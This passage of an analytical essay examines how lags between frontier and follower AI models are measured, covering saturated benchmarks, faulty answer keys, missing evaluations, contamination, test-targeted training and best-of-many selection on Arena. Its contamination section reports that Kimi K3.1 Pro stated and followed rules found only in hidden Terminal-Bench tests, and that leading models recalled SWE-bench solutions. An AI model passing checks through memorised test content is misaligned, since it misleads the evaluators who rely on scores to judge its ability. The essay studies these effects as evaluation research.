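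The rates in this example are the ones Epoch AI found for models without and with extended reasoning, so the problem arises in practice. The essay identifies one clear break of this kind in about five years, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and one possible break, the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, when agents began to improve quickly. Neither had to do with model size. The essay therefore calls it doubtful that Kimi K3 broke the Chinese trend just because it was almost twice as large as DeepSeek's V4. That seems right about size, though Moonshot could also have improved its training in other ways.

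The preliminary score did not suggest a break, since it was exactly on the Chinese trend line, as Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* (2026). The fitted lines give a lag of 6.08 months, which means that the American line reached Kimi K3's level around January 12, more than three weeks before GPT-5.3 Codex came out. The lag measured from actual releases is shorter, seemingly because American models were slightly below their own trend at that point.

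Kimi K3's later score was 1.8 points higher, which might put it above the Chinese line after all. But Claude Fable 5's score rose by 2.5 points over roughly the same period, so much of the increase may come from a shift in the whole scale.

Fitting a line uses more data than comparing adjacent models, but a single result can still have a large effect. In the essay, Anthropic's line rises by 25 points a year when the estimated score for Mythos Preview is included and by 18.1 without it.

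The adjacent models seem better for estimating how far behind Kimi K3 was, because the Chinese line also depends on older and weaker models. However, that estimate uses only three releases, so a forecast should probably use the lines. Several new models in a row well above the follower's line would be good evidence of a break in the trend.

### Averages over days and lags on release day

Because a backward-looking lag keeps growing until the follower's next release, an average over all days is longer than an average over release days. If a follower is g months behind at each release and releases a model every R months, then:

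average over all days = g + R ÷ 2

For example, if a follower releases a model every four months and is three months behind at each release, its lag rises from three months to seven between releases, then drops back to three. The average lag is five months.

Moonshot's releases in the first half of 2026 show the same pattern. The lags below are based on scores in Epoch AI's May data and start from the first American model with a higher score.

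| Moonshot's model | First better American model | Lag at release | Lag the day before Moonshot's next release | Average over the days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, January 27 | GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | 5.7 months | 8.4 months | 7.0 months |
| Kimi K2.6, April 20 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 5.0 months | 7.9 months | 6.4 months |

The two release-day lags average 5.4 months, and the average lag over every day from January 27 to July 15 is 6.7 months. The difference is 1.4 months before rounding, which is half the average interval of 2.8 months between Moonshot's releases.

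Irregular releases widen the difference between the daily average lag and the release-day lag, because long intervals reach longer lags and also contribute more days to the average. If intervals alternate between two and six months, the daily average is 2.5 months above the release-day lag, compared with two months if every interval is four months long.

Yaroslavvb's release-day lags range from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek's V3. The 23 record-setting open models came out roughly every two months, so averaging the lag over every day instead of only release days would add about a month. By Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when Amazon released the weights and 177 days behind at the time of writing, two days later.

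Epoch AI averages over days in both its May 2026 study of open-weight models and its comparison of China and the United States. Epoch's four-month figure for open models and yaroslavvb's 3.4 months for the single model GLM-5.2 are therefore less comparable than they look. They are also based on different indices and matching rules.

Epoch AI's October 2025 study instead averages over scores. It measures how many months separate the two frontiers at every score both sides have reached, and each point on the index counts equally. A year in which the frontier gains 14 points counts more than twice as much as a year in which it gains six, while a daily average gives both years the same weight. The long wait to match GPT-4 came during the slow period, so it probably raises a daily average more than an average over scores. This may partly explain why the October study found a gap of 3.5 months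 and the comparison of the two countries found seven.

A release-day lag measures how long a follower took to catch up with a particular level, while a daily average better describes how far behind it usually is. News coverage probably tends to give the release-day lag, which is shorter, because people write most about the gap just after a follower has released a strong model.

### Models that nobody tested

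All of these calculations assume that someone tested every important model. This is often untrue of private tests, because only a few organisations can run them. An evaluator with a limited budget may test each new model from the leader but only some of the follower's.

A missing result can make the lag look longer or shorter than it is. In the worked example with seven invented releases, the leader reached 50% in June 2025 and the follower in December, a lag of six months. If nobody had tested the follower's December model, its first recorded match would be its April 2026 model, and the lag would appear to be ten months. If nobody had tested the leader's June model, the leader would appear to have reached 50% in October, and the lag would appear to be two months.

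An analyst who knows which model was not tested can give a range for the lag. Suppose the leader reached a threshold on November 1, and the follower released models on the first of January, April and July. The January model fell short, nobody tested the April model, and the July model passed. The lag is five months if the April model would have passed and eight months if not.

Results on other tests can help to decide whether a model with a missing result reached the threshold. If Kimi K2.6 had no WeirdML result, Epoch AI's formula would predict 62% from the model's ECI score of 151.6. The model would then probably have reached a threshold of 50%, but its chance of having reached 60% would be close to even. This method assumes that the follower's models do as well on the missing test as on the others. If they do worse on private tests, the predicted match will often be too early.

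A composite index can score a model without every benchmark result, but it still needs enough of them. In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that missing scores were making the latest gap look too large. It named two unscored models, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, which it expected to improve on the May version of DeepSeek's R1, then the best open model with a score.

Later data show that the warning was right, although gpt-oss-120b was not the reason. In the May 2026 data, it scores 140.8, slightly below the May version of R1, which scores 142.2. The more important omission was Alibaba's July version of Qwen3, which also had no score in October and later got 145.8. Under a strict rule and with these later scores, open models were 10.5 months behind on October 31, 2025 if R1 was their best model, but 6.5 months behind if Qwen3 is included.

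Other omissions matter less. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on April 24, 2026, but has no score in the data for Epoch AI's May study. On CAISI's scale, it stood about a fifth of the way from GPT-5.4 mini to Claude Opus 4.6, which score 148.7 and 155.3 on the ECI. A very rough conversion would give it an ECI of about 150, lower than that of Kimi K2.6, which was already out. The missing score therefore probably did not change the lag.

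Mythos Preview also has no ECI score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that this does not affect Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, because Kimi K3 was far below Mythos Preview's level. The missing score does affect the score gap. On May 28, the best open model was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, the highest-scoring closed model, but about 9.4 points behind the essay's estimate for Mythos Preview.

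### Deciding which results to reject

Analysts who combine lags from many tests can check, for each threshold, whether the first recorded model from each developer was plausibly the first to reach it. If a major model is missing and would probably have changed the lag a lot, they leave that threshold out. They may also count each pair of models only once per test, even if one release passes several thresholds.

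This takes a lot of judgement, because the analyst has to guess how an untested model would have scored and decide how large a change is worth worrying about. Suppose eight of ten lags are five months long and the other two are 11 months long, and the analyst suspects that missing follower models caused the two long ones. The average lag is 6.2 months with them and 5.0 without, and neither figure is obviously wrong.

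The judgements can also be biased even if each one is reasonable. An analyst who sees an unusually long lag will look for a missing follower model, but may not look for a missing leader model when the lag is unusually short. Rejecting only suspiciously long lags would make the follower look closer than it is. It would be better to judge whether the tests cover enough models before calculating any lags.

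Yaroslavvb excluded Solar Mini by hand for a different reason, since that model did have a score. Keeping it would have set the open record too high in early 2024 and removed better open models with lower scores from the series. The exclusion seems justified, and yaroslavvb explains it, so readers can disagree.

Epoch AI relies more on a fixed rule and leaves out models with too few informative test results. This is easier to apply consistently, but it can exclude important models, as it did with the July version of Qwen3 in October 2025. An analyst can check how much such choices matter by calculating the lag with and without the doubtful results. If the two answers differ by several months, testing the missing model is usually the most useful next step.

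## Tests that have reached their ceiling

A test is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. A follower can then match the leader's score while still being well behind in ability. The measured lag is usually too short as a result, and testing more models on the same test does not correct it.

Saturation is common, though estimates vary with the definition. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the test's ceiling. They call it stagnation if the scores bunch together well below the ceiling. They rated 29 of 60 text-based tests as highly saturated.

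That count depends on a generous allowance for noise. Akhtar and colleagues compare the best and fifth-best scores on each test, but calculate the standard error as if the number of questions were its square root, so a test with 198 questions counts as having 14. If the best model on that test scores 96% and the fifth-best 93%, their index of saturation is 0.89 out of 1, which they class as high. With all 198 questions counted, it would be 0.18, or low. When they made that change for all 60 tests, fewer than one in five stayed in the same class, though the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed.

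### The same lag near the top of the scale

A gain of five percentage points is a bigger improvement near the top of a test than in the middle. Going from 50% to 55% raises the odds of a correct answer from 1 to 1.22. Going from 90% to 95% more than doubles them, from 9 to 19, because the model makes half as many mistakes. On CAISI's scale, where 200 points triple the odds, the first gain is 37 points and the second is 136.

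Near a test's ceiling, a large difference in ability can produce a tiny difference in score. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and one model's odds of answering each correctly are three times another's. If the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one scores 75%, which is 50 more correct answers. If the weaker model scores 98%, the stronger one scores 99.3%, which is fewer than three more correct answers.

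An invented example shows how a test's ceiling affects the measured lag. The leader's odds of a correct answer double every four months, and the follower stays exactly eight months behind. The analyst treats scores within two percentage points of each other as equal. Month zero is the day the leader scores 50%.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 7.5 months |
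| 16 | 94.1% | 80.0% | 7.2 months |
| 24 | 98.5% | 94.1% | 5.5 months |
| 28 | 99.2% | 97.0% | 1.7 months |
| 32 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 0 months |

The follower seems to catch up completely in two years, although its actual lag has not changed. By month 32, no model can score two points more than the follower, so it counts as level with any leader, however good.

A strict rule would give eight months in every row if the scores were exact, but with real scores it can also give strange results. Vals AI has stopped adding new models to its *GPQA Diamond* page because the test is saturated. On September 1, 2026, a Google model from February was still in first place on the page with 95.45%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20%. By a strict rule, OpenAI had been behind Google for six months because of a score difference equal to half a question.

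### DeepSeek V4 Pro on three easy tests

In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched or beat Claude Opus 4.6 on three tests near their ceiling. It scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 91% for Opus 4.6, and led on two competition mathematics tests, 97% to 92% on OTIS-AIME and 96% to 95% on PUMaC.

The one-point deficit on GPQA is about two questions, and Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own GPQA scores at two to three points. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24. On these three tests alone, DeepSeek would therefore appear to be 2.6 months behind. CAISI's overall estimate, which includes harder tests, is eight months.

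The 2.6-month lag depends on choosing Opus 4.6 as the leader. V4 Pro also equalled GPT-5.5 on PUMaC, and the two came out in the same month, so the lag could just as well be zero. On OTIS-AIME, the best score in an earlier CAISI evaluation was already 91.9%, about the same as Opus 4.6's, so matching Opus 4.6 on that test does not show that a model has reached the level of February 2026.

In *Open and Closed* (2026), the analyst firm RedMonk found similarly short lags, mainly using scores that developers reported themselves. DeepSeek took three months to match Opus 4.6 on GPQA, and MiniMax took one month on SWE-bench Verified. Open models had needed 13 to 18 months to match GPT-4 on older tests, but at most seven to match GPT-4o. RedMonk concludes that the catch-up cycle seems to be getting faster. That may be right, but scores on the older tests were also closer to the maximum by the time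 of GPT-4o, which would have shortened the lags anyway.

A saturated test is still useful for studying the past. The date each developer first scored 60% on GPQA remains just as informative, because the test could distinguish stronger models from weaker ones at that level.

### Wrong answer keys

The real ceiling of a test is often below 100%. If the answer key is wrong on 10% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 90%. An analyst who does not know about the errors will think scores can still rise.

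GPQA may have a ceiling of this kind. GPT-6 Astra has the best score on Artificial Analysis' page, 96.3%, which is less than a point above Vals AI's figure for the Google model from February. The highest ECI score was between 156 and 157 at the end of February, and GPT-6 Astra scores 166. A gain of nearly ten points on the ECI therefore came with almost no gain on GPQA. The seven or eight questions that GPT-6 Astra still misses may have incorrect answer keys, or they may be very hard.

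In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts review 308 answers that had been marked wrong on six physics tests. Only 19 were real mistakes by the model. In 194 cases the question or the official solution was faulty, and in the other 95 the grading was wrong. For example, one automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

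The experts then corrected or removed the faulty questions. The effect on the comparison between Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was as follows:

| Test | Questions before and after | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.0% → 72.8% | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.5% → 84.2% | 61.0% → 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 23.4% → 66.7% | 32.3% → 87.5% |

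On the first two tests, Kimi K3 was level with GPT-5.6 Sol before the corrections and behind it afterwards. In HLE-Physics, the physics part of a difficult exam called Humanity's Last Exam, 86 of the 202 questions turned out to be faulty, so the highest achievable score is around 57%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also scored 47.0%, so three leading models had almost the same score. If the faults had not been found, progress would have seemed to stall at about half marks.

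The new gap on HLE-Physics is probably too large, though. The experts reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt of an earlier run, so every question they removed had counted against that model. Kimi K3 may have received credit for some of them. The three-point gap on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, amounts to only one or two questions and could be noise.

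CritPt, a set of research-level problems, gives the best evidence that faulty marking can hide a gap. After the experts reviewed its questions, regardless of how the models had done on them, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Kimi K3 grew from nine points to 21, or about 11 questions. Its odds of a correct answer went from 1.6 times Kimi K3's to 3.5 times. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier scores come from Artificial Analysis, which used more of the questions and a different grading procedure.

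Older tests have such faults too. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in 2% of one mathematics test and 42% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes answer keys that treat percentage growth as linear, and a grader that could reject "4.00" because the key has "4". Yet the best models score about 96% on GSM8K, by RedMonk's figures, so they must give the expected answer to most of its invalid questions. The share of invalid questions is therefore a poor guide to a test's ceiling.

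### Tests that nearly every model fails

A test can also be too hard to measure a lag. If the follower's models fail almost everything, they can improve a lot without a visible change in score, so the measured gap doesn't close.

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, has 48 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of them in a single run. If a follower's model has a quarter of GPT-5 Pro's chance of solving each problem, it should solve one or two, but it has almost a one-in-five chance of solving none. If the follower's previous model had a quarter of the new model's chance on each problem, it would usually have solved none either. Both models may therefore score zero even though the follower's chance of solving each problem has quadrupled.

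Multiple-choice tests have a floor at the level of guessing. Epoch AI found that most models trained with fewer than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations scored no better than chance on GPQA Diamond. Above that level, each tenfold increase in computing added about 12 percentage points to the score. A developer that stayed below the threshold could have used ten times as much computing as before and appeared to make no progress.

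An average of completed lags leaves out these open gaps. When the follower starts to score above the test's floor, it may pass several thresholds in one release, which looks like a sudden leap.

### Changing the tests

The obvious remedy is to replace tests as models reach their ceiling. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and suggests that new tests drop at least one of the usual features: tasks that are text-only, short, easy to grade and within the reach of human experts. A test could, for instance, use images, or unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check.

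New tests may not last long either. The same article reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80% on a test of reasoning over long texts, where earlier models had scored less than 40%. Interconnects estimates that the focus of testing changes every 12 to 18 months. A test could therefore stop being useful in the 16 months between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, the release that Epoch AI's 2024 study credits with matching GPT-4.

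Composite indices deal with saturated tests by linking old and new tests on one scale. Cloutier and colleagues, who work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, instead divide the history of language models into three eras and use different tests for each. They argue that makers design a test to separate the models of the day, developers improve on it until it saturates, and then people lose interest. They also think that the gap between developers moves in cycles, in which one developer finds a new method and jumps ahead, and the others work out what it did and copy it.

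| Era | Tests named | Closed model to match | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA, MMLU-Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 20 months |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | AIME, Humanity's Last Exam and others | o1-preview | R1 (May version) | 8.5 months |
| Agentic, since 2025 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking, DeepSWE | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
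| | | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The first era's tests cover school mathematics, short programs and general knowledge. The second era's are much harder exams, and the third era's involve longer work such as software engineering and web research. Cloutier and colleagues ran most of the tests themselves, with the software and settings in use when each open model came out. Running the tests this way is more consistent than collecting developers' own figures.

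The combined score is a plain average across the tests, with each result expressed relative to the best of the era, which is set to 100. At the start of the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 70B scored 39.9, a gap of 35.8 points. The gap at the start of the second era was 12.1 points.

Those two gaps are not really comparable, because they come from different tests. Dividing by the best score also does not correct for saturation, and it can produce a larger gap for a pair that is closer in ability. If the leader scores 95% on an easy test and the follower 91%, the scaled gap is about four points, and the leader's odds of a correct answer are 1.9 times the follower's. If they score 40% and 36% on a hard test, the scaled gap is ten points, but the leader's odds are only 1.2 times the follower's.

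The scaling matters less for the closing times, which depend only on when the follower's composite reaches the leader's. When DeepSeek's V3 matched GPT-4o at the end of the first era, both had scores around 95. In the agentic era, both matches happened well below the ceiling, at composite scores of 56.3 and 72.4, so changing the tests seems to have solved the ceiling problem there.

### Does the time halve with each era?

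Cloutier and colleagues conclude from these results that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. The sequence of 20, 8.5 and about five months fits that conclusion well, but it contains only three starting points, and the team chose all of them after the fact.

They call their choice of models subjective but in line with expert opinion, and say they picked the tests by "personal taste and popularity". They kept Humanity's Last Exam despite its known faults because nothing similar could replace it. They also warn that developers can train for public tests, and that a benchmark is an imperfect guide to real work. They prefer to use Claude Fable 5, even though Kimi K3 beats it on their composite.

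Another possible objection is that longer safety testing now delays the release of closed models, which would make followers appear to catch up faster. The authors reply that such delays are not new. GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, and they estimate a delay of 114 days for Fable 5. This answers the objection fairly well, because counting from the end of training would add more to the older lag than to the newer one.

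The dates are a bigger problem. The 20 months seem to run from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, but OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers only in March 2023, which would make the gap about 17 months. Even that may be too long, because Llama 3.1 405B scored 86, ten points more than a match required, and already matched the much stronger GPT-4. A weaker open model had probably matched GPT-3.5 Turbo earlier. The second era's gap shrinks from 8.5 months to 5.3 if the real comparison was with the full o1.

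With those two corrections, the gap is at most 17 months in the first era, then 5.3, then 4.8 or 6. Almost all of the fall happens between the first era and the second. Choosing a different first-era model lowers the first figure by a similar amount, since DeepSeek matched GPT-4o in about seven months, although saturation may have shortened that time.

If time-to-match were halving, the lag should also shrink on a measure that stays the same. On the Progress Index, Raschka finds that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. These are lags at release rather than the time taken to match a chosen model, but they show no halving between 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI's average for the lag went from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which combines 17 tests, finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has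 grown since.

The best evidence for continued narrowing comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which yaroslavvb found that the lag fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended this trend and projected that the lag would reach zero around December 3, 2026. On that date, by Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on the company's Progress Index.

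Dborin had not taken the forecast seriously, because the same calculation across 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis gave a flat average lag of just under five months. The lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two in coding but had risen moderately on most of the other measures. Two of the agentic era's tests cover software work, the field in which open models have gained most, which may partly explain that era's short closing times.

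The evidence fits a single large fall in time-to-match better than repeated halving. Open models needed well over a year to match GPT-4, and since late 2024 they have mostly needed three to eight months. A fourth era could test this, but measuring it would probably require new tests again. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis introduced its own benchmark, GDPx. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law.

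## How contamination and training aimed at the test create false catch-up

A lag can also shrink on a test that is nowhere near its ceiling, if the follower's score rises by more than its ability. Four practices can have this effect. They differ in how much of the gain carries over to new tasks:

| Practice | What carries over to new tasks | Catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test's own questions or answers (contamination) | Very little | Mostly false |
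| Training on tasks made to resemble the test (test-targeted training) | Most of the gain on similar questions, often much less elsewhere | Partial, sometimes real |
| Trying many versions of a model on the test and publishing the best score | Real differences between versions, but not luck | Partly or wholly false |
| Training on a stronger model's outputs (distillation) | Much of the gain, on the kinds of task the outputs cover | Mostly real, but narrower |

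Contamination is often accidental, because developers train on text collected from all over the internet.

### What five extra points do to a lag

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). That is about one point a month. Suppose that, in February, a follower released a model that would score 75% on similar tasks it had never seen. The leader passed 75% about six months earlier, so the follower is about six months behind. If contamination adds five points, the model scores 80% and appears to be only about one month behind.

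If the leader's old score was also too high, the two errors partly cancel:

months removed = (follower's extra points − leader's extra points) ÷ leader's points per month

If contamination or training aimed at the test added five points to the follower's score and three to the leader's, and the leader gained one point a month, the measured lag would be two months too short. The error also depends on the leader's pace. If the leader gained two points a month and only the follower's score had the five extra points, the lag would be two and a half months too short.

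### Why the timing favours followers

Time-to-match compares a follower's new model with an older model from the leader, so the follower has usually had longer to learn from the test. For example, the original GPT-4 could not have trained on GPQA, which came out eight months later, in November 2023. DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 405B, which matched GPT-4 in May and July 2024, came out when the questions had been online for months, though their developers may well have kept GPQA out of the training data.

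*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways a published test spreads: text collected from the web contains copies of the test files, blog posts and teaching materials discuss the solutions, training sets include similar questions, and developers who want a higher score deliberately train on the test.

Release schedules add to the follower's advantage. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Chinese developers can spend that time improving their scores on public tests. Interconnects considers this probably the largest reason they stay near the frontier. Some of the resulting catch-up is real, because the follower's model is available sooner, but the shorter delay also means that the follower's training ends later relative to the test's publication.

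Followers have a smaller advantage when a test uses material that was public long before the test came out. The bug fixes behind SWE-bench Verified were already on the internet, so leaders could have trained on them too.

### Test questions in pretraining data

A base model has only been through pretraining. Given a few solved questions and a new one, it often writes more questions in the same style after its answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses this behaviour to look for contamination in four Chinese base models. It counts a test question as leaked only if a model reproduced the full question and its reference answer when neither was in the input.

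Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, including a typo in one problem. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 35% of GPQA-Main, the larger set that contains GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, less than 1% of GSM8K and none of GPQA-Main.

The researchers then marked every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell from 78.0 to 76.5.

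This correction is too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. The published figures allow a rough calculation of how ERNIE did on the questions it did not reproduce:

| Test | Leaked questions | Original score | Score with leaked questions marked wrong | Score on the other questions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% |
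| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the other questions, so the leaks may have added only about five points on GSM8K and even less on the other two tests. However, only six HumanEval problems are left, and ERNIE may have memorised some of the remaining questions without reproducing them exactly. The results are strong evidence of contamination, but they don't prove that ERNIE is the weakest of the four models.

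Outsiders can't run this check on closed frontier models, because their developers don't publish the base models. The study therefore can't show whether followers' models are more contaminated than leaders' models.

### What leading models remembered of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI used a different method to test GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the details of each SWE-bench Verified task and up to 15 turns to draw out what the tested model had memorized about it. All three models reproduced parts of the original bug fixes or task descriptions for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

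Such memories are especially useful on this test because many of its tasks are faulty. OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model often failed them, and 59% of those reviewed had serious problems. In one, the hidden checks require a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning showed that it remembered a required setting from the software's release notes.

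About 82 of the test's tasks, or 16%, are faulty, so a model that failed them all could score at most 84%. Mythos Preview reportedly scored 93.9%, so it passed at least 50 or so of them. It may have passed some by skilfully guessing what the original programmers would have done, but memory probably helped.

OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The effect on time-to-match is hard to predict because both sides' scores are probably too high and nobody has measured which side gained more.

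### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives a model practical computer tasks and grades the results with hidden tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker that tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In 23% of its attempts, the model stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests, which its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the auditors changed a task to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 Pro still followed the old rule.

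*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment and found possible hidden rules in K3.1 Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for Kimi K3. One task was to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, though the task mentions none. Music textbooks give similar ranges, so the model could have guessed them, but the difference between the two models is harder to explain by guessing.

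The hidden rules probably entered during the later stages of training. The new model has the same base as Kimi K3, and the main difference is that it had much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If the model writes out every rule it recalls, recall affects about 14% of tasks, so it can't have added more than about 14 points to the score. The actual gain is probably much smaller, because the model would have passed some of those tasks anyway and failed others even with recall. But the model may also use rules it doesn't write out, in which case the gain could exceed 14 points.

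### Training on similar tasks

Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can raise its score on a public test without using any of the test's questions, by building many training tasks that closely mimic it. According to Interconnects, many companies buy training data for the tests on which they are behind. This is especially convenient for a follower, since the leader's scores show where to improve.

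Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how far such gains carry over. They searched part of the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose essentially the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a programming test, and for 76% of problems from the programming competition site CodeForces.

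The usual filters look for matching text and miss nearly all of these. The filters Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5 would have removed less than 1% of them, and the best single method removed 6.5%. Developers on both sides could therefore have this problem without knowing it.

The team then trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half the model had not seen. Scores on a related test of detective puzzles did not improve. When only four in every 10,000 training examples were duplicates, roughly the rate in Olmo's real data, accuracy on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points.

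So the model became better at MuSR questions without becoming better at reasoning about stories in general. The evidence that its general reasoning didn't improve is fairly weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles, where a modest improvement might not have been visible. The team also found no MuSR duplicates in the data it searched, so the experiment shows what realistic contamination could do, but not whether it affected published MuSR scores.

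Other training carries over better to other tests. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a coding model that first learned separate skills used in fixing software, and then learned to work as an agent. Learning the skills first also helped on SWE-bench-Live, which gets new tasks every month, and on a version of the test with other programming languages. The benefit shrank as the model got more agent training.

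Developers also build real ability by training models on tasks like those in the test. A model that has practised fixing thousands of bugs should be better at fixing bugs, so not all of its gain on a bug-fixing test is false catch-up. The gain is misleading only to the extent that the test is narrower than the ability people take it to measure.

Slightly altering a test's tasks can help show how far a model's gain extends beyond the original test. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. The comparison also includes no leading American models, and if they fell by about 15 points too, the measured lag would hardly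 change.

### Choosing the best of many versions

The voting website Arena allowed some developers to test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4, and ten from Google.

To see how much this helps, they entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 points and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The best American rating rose four points a month until early 2025. At that pace, 17 points equal about four months of progress, and 38 points equal more than nine.

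Each copy's rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If that is the usual 95% interval, the standard error is about ten points, and the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high by luck alone, which is equivalent to five months of progress. The winner's curse is worse here than on an ordinary test because an analyst who sees only the published rating can't tell how many attempts there were.

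Versions that really differ give a developer more to choose from. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points higher than a single version, though the summary of their findings reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions. The lower estimate seems more plausible given the experiment. Part of the gain is real, since the developer has found a version that voters prefer, but that version may be no better at mathematics or programming.

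When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating near the top of Arena for its Maverick model, but the rated version was an experimental one tuned for conversation and differed from the one people could download. An analyst who used that rating would have credited open models with a level that no downloadable model had shown.

Arena's policies also helped the leaders. Developers receive many of the questions that users ask their models, and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. If Google and OpenAI used their data this way, Arena may have made open models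 look further behind than they were.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on Arena and had complained that voters saw them too rarely. The researchers disclose this, and the ratings of the identical copies are hard to dispute.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a follower trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing distillation to Chinese developers, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, but how much they distill and how much it helps are unknown.

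The essay tries to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for an unusual acceleration. Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American ones since the period from August to October 2025. The author rightly doubts this estimate. The index uses visible tests that are easy to train for, catching up may simply be easier than leading, and the analysis focuses on the two Chinese companies that improved fastest.

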